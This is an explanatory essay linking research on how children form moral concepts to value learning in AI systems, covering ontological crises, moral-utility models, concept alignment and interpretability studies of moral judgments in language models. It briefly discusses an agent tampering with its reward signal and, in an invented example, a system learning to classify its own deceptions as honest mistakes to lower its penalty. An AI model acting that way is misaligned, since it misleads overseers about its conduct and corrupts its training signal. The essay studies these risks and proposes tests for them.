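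The second and third responses often occur together, but they are different, since a farmer can regard pigs as food and still think people owe them a good life. *Values Over Virtues (2025)* proposes another explanation, that children come to accept eating some animals by seeing how important food is in their culture. A girl who learned this could care about pigs as much as before but think a family meal matters more, much as some Chinese participants seemed to rank modesty above honesty.

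The differences between age groups fit the second and third responses best. British adults classify farm animals as food more often than children do, and think pigs deserve worse treatment than children think they do. But these comparisons cannot show that any child's view of pigs changed, much less that finding out about meat changed it. Today's ten-year-olds are growing up with different books, diets and arguments about animals than their parents did. Young adults also rated pigs lower than older adults did, which doesn't fit a steady decline with age.

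Hahn and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers randomly assigned adults to eat beef or nuts. Those who ate the beef then expressed less moral concern for animals and judged them less capable of suffering. Eating beef seems to have changed both the value and the factual belief that made eating it uncomfortable. People can change in this way without learning anything new. A child who has eaten ham since infancy may likewise find it easier to doubt that pigs suffer than to give up ham.

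Many children seem to live with the conflict for a time, perhaps because they don't fully notice it. Piazza, Simpson and McGuire (2023), in *Why children moralise harm to animals but not meat*, suggest that what children eat, what they know about food production and what they think is right may be disconnected. A seven-year-old could know that bacon comes from pigs and that hurting pigs is wrong without connecting the two.

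The closest thing to evidence of individual change is people's memories. In *Early Attempts to Stop Eating Meat*, McGuire, Sabet and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,063 people in Britain aged 18 to 26. Nearly half said they had thought about giving up meat while growing up, and about half of those had done so, some for only a few days and others up to the time of the survey. In a longer survey, 461 people who had considered it said they first had the idea at about eleven, on average. The most common prompt was concern for animals, which 29 percent mentioned. Fewer described a sudden discovery, such as "I realised I was eating an animal," or an experience such as seeing dead pigs in a truck.

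Finding out can therefore change what a young person does, but the change rarely seems to last. Of the 181 people in the longer survey who had stopped eating meat and said what happened next, 162 had gone back to it. More people stuck with it in the first survey, where 26 percent of those who stopped said they had done so permanently. Parental support was the strongest predictor of being able to stop, but parents had been more supportive of starting again than of stopping. Some children who apparently decided that pigs don't matter may have had little control over what they ate.

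On this evidence, many young people try to match their diet to their concern for animals, then return to meat and live with whatever conflict remains. When McGuire and colleagues asked why they had started eating meat again, they usually cited taste, health, family or friends, and convenience. Fewer than one in ten gave a moral reason, such as feeling that one person's diet makes no difference. This suggests that they changed their behavior without first deciding that animals mattered less. But they were recalling their reasons years later, and someone whose concern for pigs had slowly faded after she went back to eating ham might remember only that she had missed the taste.

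## What the childhood evidence suggests for value concepts in learning systems

A girl who is fond of pigs and learns where ham comes from has to work out what her fondness means for eating it. A machine can face a similar problem if its programmers define its goal using one model of the world and it later adopts a better model that doesn't contain the things named in the goal. Peter de Blanc (2011) called this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, where an ontology is an agent's model of what things exist and how they behave.

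His example is an agent that knows classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Temperature depends on how atoms move. If the agent switches to quantum physics, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and its new model may not include them at all. Because the goal ranks arrangements of atoms, it would then no longer rank anything in the agent's model.

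Programmers could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of the agent's own inputs, such as a reward signal, which stay the same whatever the agent learns about physics. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the signal only stands in for changes in the world, and the agent might tamper with it. Similarly, a child who only wanted to avoid being scolded would never have to rethink that goal after learning something new about lies or pigs, but few parents would want that to be their child's only goal.

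### Carrying a goal into a new model

De Blanc assumes that the goal is a utility function, which gives every possible state of the world a number for how desirable it is. The agent has such a function, U, for its old model but not for its new one. His solution is to build a map, φ, that matches each new state to one or more old states. The new state then takes the utility of its old counterpart, or an average if it has several:

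$$U_{\text{new}}(s) = \sum_{t} \phi(t \mid s)\,U(t)$$

Here φ(t | s) is the probability that the new state s corresponds to the old state t.

De Blanc finds the map by comparing the two models' predictions. He translates a state from the new model into the old one, uses the old model to predict what an action would do, and translates the result back with a second map. With good maps, the result nearly matches what the new model predicts directly. The maps should also preserve what the agent would see in each state. Both conditions should also hold when starting from the old model. A program starts with random maps and keeps making small changes that reduce the total mismatch.

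De Blanc tried this on an agent that starts with a model of a corridor four squares long. It can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. The agent then discovers that the corridor has five squares. The table shows the best map from ten runs of the program. The last column applies the same map to a goal he did not consider, standing on the third of the four old squares.

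| New square | Matching old square | Utility if the goal was the right end | Utility if the goal was old square 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

For de Blanc's own goal, the agent should obviously go to the new right end. The other goal is harder because old square 3 was both the third from the left and the one next to the right end, and in the longer corridor these are different squares. The map gives full value to the square next to the right end and half to the third from the left. A programmer might have wanted the reverse, and the old utility function doesn't record which description mattered.

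De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite list of states and takes too much computation for large ones. He notes that people also face ontological crises and recommends studying how they reinterpret their values. Research on children's moral concepts bears on that question, although the psychologists who did it were studying a different one.

### Where the penalty goes

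This invented example shows how a concept can split after a system has learned a penalty for it. Suppose a system answers people's questions and loses points for every false statement. It learned the size of the penalty from 100 false answers that human raters had marked down by an average of 6 points. Its model then had only one category, "false statement." Later it learns to separate mistakes from deceptions, and finds that 60 of the 100 answers were deceptions and 40 were mistakes.

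| Kind of statement | Cases | Raters' average penalty | Penalty if copied | Penalty if refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 60 | 9 | 6 | 9 |
| Mistake | 40 | 1.5 | 6 | 1.5 |

Copying gives both new categories the old penalty, as De Blanc's formula does if both match the old state "false statement." Refitting uses the cases that were originally penalized to calculate a separate penalty for each category. In this example refitting is clearly better, because the raters had objected mainly to deception all along and the single category had obscured this.

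But refitting depends on what is in the record. If the raters couldn't tell what the system had known, they would have marked down deceptions and mistakes alike by about 6, and refitting would give the same result as copying. If all 100 answers were deceptions, the record would contain no ratings of mistakes. The designers would have to choose between forgiving mistakes, which assumes the raters cared about deceit, and penalizing them fully, which assumes they cared about accuracy.

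If mistakes carry a lower penalty than deceptions, further training would also reward the system for classifying its own deceptions as mistakes. If 40 percent of deceptions were classified this way, the average penalty for deception would fall to 6, the same as under copying. People have a similar weakness. Adults who had just eaten beef, for example, judged animals less capable of suffering.

Children who call an honest mistake a lie but excuse the speaker need neither procedure, because their blame already depends on what the speaker intended. To find out whether the same is true of a machine, researchers would have to check what its penalty depends on before teaching it the difference between a lie and a mistake.

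### Learning how much other people count

De Blanc keeps the values and changes the model of the world. Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, do nearly the opposite. They propose a mathematical model of how children learn to weigh one person's welfare against another's. Each person i gets some amount of welfare, R, from a state of the world s, and the person's moral utility combines their own welfare with everyone else's:

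$$U_i(s) = (1-\gamma_i)\,R_i(s) + \gamma_i \sum_{j \neq i} \alpha_{ij}\,R_j(s)$$

The number γ runs from 0, for someone completely selfish, to 1. The number α is how much person i cares about person j in particular.

For example, suppose Ana can eat a snack or give it to her hungrier brother. The snack is worth 2 to her and 6 to him, her γ is 0.4, and her α for her brother is 0.8. Eating it scores 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, and giving it away scores 0.4 × 0.8 × 6 = 1.92, so she should give it away. If her α for him were only 0.2, giving it away would score 0.48, and she should eat it.

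Nobody could learn a separate α for every person they will ever meet, so Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues derive it from a few general principles:

$$\alpha_{ij} = b_{ij} + \sum_{p} w_i^p\,f^p(i,j)$$

Each f is 1 if the two people have a certain relationship and 0 if they do not. The relationships include being family, belonging to the same group, exchanging favors, belonging to a wider cooperative community and simply being a person. Each w is the weight person i gives to that relationship. The term b covers special feelings for an individual, such as a child's attachment to a parent.

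A learner cannot see these weights and has to infer them from what people do. The model assumes that people usually choose the option with the higher expected utility, EU, but sometimes don't:

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta\,EU(a,s))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\,EU(a',s))}$$

The larger β is, the more reliably they choose the better option. The learner then applies Bayes' rule, which updates a belief according to how well it predicted the evidence:

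$$P(W_i \mid \text{choices}) \propto P(\text{choices} \mid W_i)\,P(W_i)$$

Suppose an observer starts out thinking that Ana's α for her brother is equally likely to be 0.8 or 0.2, and that β is 1. Ana has a 67 percent chance of giving him the snack if α is 0.8, and a 33 percent chance if it is 0.2. After seeing her give it to him once, the observer should be 67 percent confident that α is 0.8, and after three such choices, about 90 percent. In the full model, the learner can also assume that members of a group have similar weights, so watching a few of them helps to predict the rest.

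Once the learner has worked out other people's weights, it has to choose its own. In the model, learners move toward the weights of people they care about and also adjust their weights to fit their feelings for individuals. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues describe a father with homophobic views who discovers that his child is gay. He may come to give more weight to people in general, redraw his group to include his child, or love the child less. The girl who learned about ham has similar choices.

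In one set of simulations, 20 agents began by favoring family and their own group. When a quarter of each generation formed an attachment to someone at random, impartial principles dominated after three generations. When agents mostly formed attachments to those they already met often, the shift took about ten generations. The shift hardly happened when agents did not adjust their weights to fit their feelings. These results show what follows from the simulations' assumptions, and no children took part.

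The model suits cases where people agree about the facts but rank their concerns differently, as Chinese and Canadian children seem to do with modesty and honesty. But it holds fixed what counts as welfare, which relationships can matter, and who belongs to which family or group. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues leave to future work how people learn what counts as welfare, or as moral at all. Everyone in the model also has the same expectations about what an action will do, so nobody acts on a false belief, and the model cannot represent the difference between a mistake and a deception. An account of a child who both reorganizes a concept and reweighs her concerns would have to combine this model with something like de Blanc's.

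### Whether shared concepts must come first

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues suggest that machines could learn human values in the same way, by starting with abstract principles and inferring the weights from what people do. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) argue in *Concept Alignment* that before anyone can give an AI system human values, the system and its users must share the concepts in which they express those values.

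Rane and colleagues take one example from Piaget. A young child watches someone pour juice from a short, wide glass into a tall, thin one and says there is now more juice. An adult who understands volume says the amount is the same. Rane and colleagues point out that the two might struggle to agree on a fair way to divide the juice. They also describe an image classifier that learned to apply the label "wolf" to snow, because its pictures of wolves had snow in the background. A rule for protecting wolves would be useless in such a system, however firmly the system followed it.

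The wolf example is convincing, but the juice example partly undermines the argument. The child and the adult may both want equal shares and disagree only about which shares are equal. If so, they share a value before they share the concept of volume. The adult can also avoid the quarrel by using identical glasses. People therefore need shared concepts to apply a value in the same way, which is a weaker claim than saying they need those concepts to hold the value in common.

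Values can also shape concepts. Chinese adults who approved of a modest denial did not call it a lie, and Britons who called a farm animal "food" tended to think it deserved worse treatment. If concepts and values shape each other, engineers cannot finish aligning the concepts before they start on the values. Rane and colleagues accept that people only partly share concepts such as love and democracy, and refine them through conversation. They propose a minimum standard for machines based on the understanding people ordinarily share, which is more realistic than a perfect match.

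In *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, the philosopher Travis LaCroix (2022) proposes a different precondition, language. LaCroix compares a machine to a mechanic or an estate agent, who acts for a customer but knows things the customer does not. On this view, misaligned values are mainly a problem of missing information, and only language can carry enough information to solve the complicated cases. Rane and colleagues agree that language is vital but deny that it is sufficient, since two speakers can use one word for different things. Some children, for example, call an honest mistake a "lie". The two positions are compatible, because LaCroix claims only that language is necessary.

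### Teaching values in stages

The engineer Ali Minai thinks the order of training matters. Developers usually train a language model first to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, and then to prefer acceptable answers. In *Position Paper*, Minai (2025) compares this to civilizing an adult who grew up among wolves, except that the model already has vast knowledge. Minai expects the result to be a thin layer of good behavior that users can break through.

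Minai proposes instead to train an agent in stages of growing complexity and to teach it values at every stage, at a level that matches what it can do. People housebreak a dog early, before its choices become too complicated, and a child who learns not to throw tantrums is likely to become a more responsible adult. The aim is to embed values so deeply that violating them becomes "mentally intolerable for the agent." Minai reports no experiment and admits that even such alignment could fail under stress or bad influences, as it can in people.

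Research on children gives some reasons for doubt. Early lessons are often crude, and children later revise them. An agent that had deeply absorbed "false statements are bad" before it could recognize a mistake might resist the correction that five-year-olds eventually accept. Minai also wants agents to tolerate correction, but it is unclear how they could if they found departing from their early lessons intolerable. Learning a value early also doesn't guarantee acting on it. The three-year-olds in Boston who said they should share half their stickers gave away an eighth of them.

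Minai would also need a sequence of stages to teach, and psychologists have not confirmed the best-known one, Kohlberg's. Language models don't seem to pass through it. Kasat (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, classified more than 600 answers from 13 models to six moral dilemmas. Most answers matched Kohlberg's two highest stages, regardless of model size, whereas most adults reason at stage four. Some models chose actions that their stated reasons did not support. Kasat raises the possibility that training has taught the models to sound like mature moral reasoners without any such development.

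### Moral and conventional standards in language models

A better test of a model's moral concepts would vary the case, as Turiel did with children. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, took a step in this direction with 14 models of between 1 billion and 14 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. They wrote pairs of short phrases that differed by a few words, such as comforting or mocking a crying child. The worse version described something immoral in some pairs and something rude, unwise, badly made or poorly reasoned in others. Five people who didn't know the study's purpose rated the pairs, and the researchers kept 227 pairs.

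They then looked for the parts of each model that produce its verdicts, concentrating on attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to later ones. They copied a head's output from one version of a phrase to the other and measured how much the model's answer changed. The ten heads that mattered most for moral verdicts mattered about as much for the others. Their share of the total effect on moral pairs was 1.00 times their share on the other pairs when the prompt included the word "morally," and 0.90 times when it didn't.

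Removing these heads reduced a model's preference for the better version by a fifth to a quarter, for moral and other pairs alike. But the models could distinguish between the standards. When Liga and colleagues had them complete a phrase with "is a matter of," the models favored the standard the human raters had chosen 81 to 92 percent of the time. In seven of eight models, interfering with this information weakened moral verdicts by 2 to 11 percent, and other verdicts less or not at all.

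The same machinery could produce two kinds of verdict in these models, as it may in a four-year-old's brain, so the models may not resemble a toddler with a single idea of "not allowed." Unlike Turiel's interviews, these pairs do not vary whether an act is permitted. Only 22 of the pairs concerned etiquette, so they are better evidence about evaluation in general than about conventions.

### Intentions and facts about harm in language models

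Direct tests of intention against outcome are harder to find. *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) concerns a related effect, in which people are more likely to call a side effect intentional if it is bad. This effect is about how outcomes change judgments of intention, so the study does not show whether a model condemns bad intentions or bad outcomes. Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, repeated eight psychology experiments on four models and found that how closely the models matched human answers varied by experiment. The models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, are now several generations old.

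Two studies disagree about whether models condemn acts because of harm. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that the model Qwen3 rated acts as more wrong when it also rated them as more harmful. Altering the model to imitate disgust made it condemn acts more overall, but the link between harm and wrongness remained.

*Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?* tested GPT-4o, o1-Preview and GPT-5 on harmless but taboo acts like those in Haidt's stories. The models' ratings of how bothersome an act was predicted condemnation, while their ratings of harm did not. Because the acts involve little harm, however, harm ratings had little chance of predicting condemnation. In a second experiment, GPT-5 consistently condemned such acts but often helped when a user asked for assistance with them. A model's moral verdicts are therefore an unreliable guide to its behavior, as are three-year-olds' opinions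 about sharing stickers.

Both results are correlations. To find out whether a verdict depends on a fact, researchers have to change the fact, as they did with the animal that liked being hit. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) altered 2,939 real dilemmas from an internet forum but kept the moral conflict the same, to test whether judgments stayed stable when nothing should have changed them. The animal stories differ because they change a fact that should affect the verdict.

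Any such test needs careful controls. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that models gave different moral judgments when the researchers changed only the option labels, from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)." Children's answers also depend on wording, but it is usually easier to guess why.

### Following a moral concept through training

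Machines are much easier to study than children in one respect, because developers can save copies of a single model throughout its training and researchers can examine each copy.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, examined 37 copies of a small model, OLMo-2 1B, saved every 1,000 steps over the first 36,000 steps of training. For each copy, Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe, a simple classifier that sorts sentences using only the model's internal activity. One set of sentences differed by a single morally loaded word, as in "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman." Probes began to separate these after 1,000 steps.

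Another set used milder words whose moral meaning depended on the rest of the sentence. Some of these pairs varied the motive, such as lying to one's parents to protect a brother or to humiliate him. The probe could not tell the sentences in this set apart until about step 5,000. The order looks like that of children who learn that "lie" is a bad word before they can sort out who is lying. But Reblitz-Richardson warns that the timing partly reflects how easily the answer can be read from single words. Distinguishing two motives for a deliberate lie is also different from excusing an accident. A probe can also find information that the model never uses in its answers.

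*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) also measured how similarly OLMo-2 1B represents six kinds of moral concern, using 37 copies of the model saved during training. The overall arrangement formed within the first 2,000 to 5,000 steps, and the concerns then slowly became more distinct. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) compared seven larger models before and after their developers trained them to follow instructions. Five kinds of moral concern were already distinguishable in all seven before this training, although the study set a low bar for that. The training then changed some of them selectively.

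These findings count against one part of Minai's view, the comparison of a model trained only to predict text to someone raised by wolves. Such a model already represents many moral distinctions. It may still have no tendency to act on them, which is Minai's main worry.

Reblitz-Richardson also found a hint that how a model is taught matters. The probes were about equally accurate, at 74 or 75 percent, after further training on moral stories, on bare statements such as "Stealing is wrong," or on text unrelated to morality. But a modest amount of random noise made the probe fail in 10 of the model's 16 layers after training on the bare statements, compared with 6 or 7 after the other two. This is one small model, and the unrelated text did as well as the stories, so the result is stronger evidence against training on bare statements than for training on stories.

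### What to test and what to expect

A child who hits her brother sees him cry, and she knows from experience how it feels to be hurt. She may feel bad, and he may hit her back. She also has years to connect these experiences with the word "wrong." In Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' model, a child's attachment to a parent starts moral learning. A language model trained on text has no body to injure, no parent and no playmates. In OLMo-2, the arrangement of moral concerns took shape in the first few thousand steps of training.

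A language model also learns evaluations and facts from the same sentences. Writers who mention lying usually condemn it, and most are adults who already distinguish lies from mistakes. A model might therefore learn the two concepts separately from the start rather than by dividing a broader one. If it produces the sentence "hitting is wrong because it hurts", it may have learned the verdict and the reason together as things people say. Some children learn rules this way too, but they can check at least some of the reasons against what they see and feel.

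For these reasons, the childhood evidence can suggest tests for models, but it does not predict that they will judge by outcomes before intentions or keep a value when their beliefs about the world change. Researchers could ask models at successive points in training whether a harmful act would be wrong if every authority allowed it, and whether a harmless one would be wrong if a rule forbade it. They could also give models matched stories about accidents and failed attempts, and ask separately whether the act was wrong, whether the person was bad and whether he should be punished.

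Invented cases would be especially useful, because a model may have been trained on the standard stories and their published answers. If researchers describe a new animal that enjoys being hit and the model still classifies hitting it as wrong, its answer probably doesn't depend on pain. If the answer changes, they should check that it also changes for a different animal and a different kind of harm, since the model could have learned the response from text about the original experiment.

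Researchers could also test the false-statement example experimentally. They would train a small model to avoid false statements on examples where every falsehood was deliberate, then teach it to recognize honest mistakes. If the model still avoided mistakes as strongly as deceptions, the penalty would have been copied to both. If it became more tolerant of mistakes, researchers would need to check that it had not also started treating its own deceptions as mistakes.
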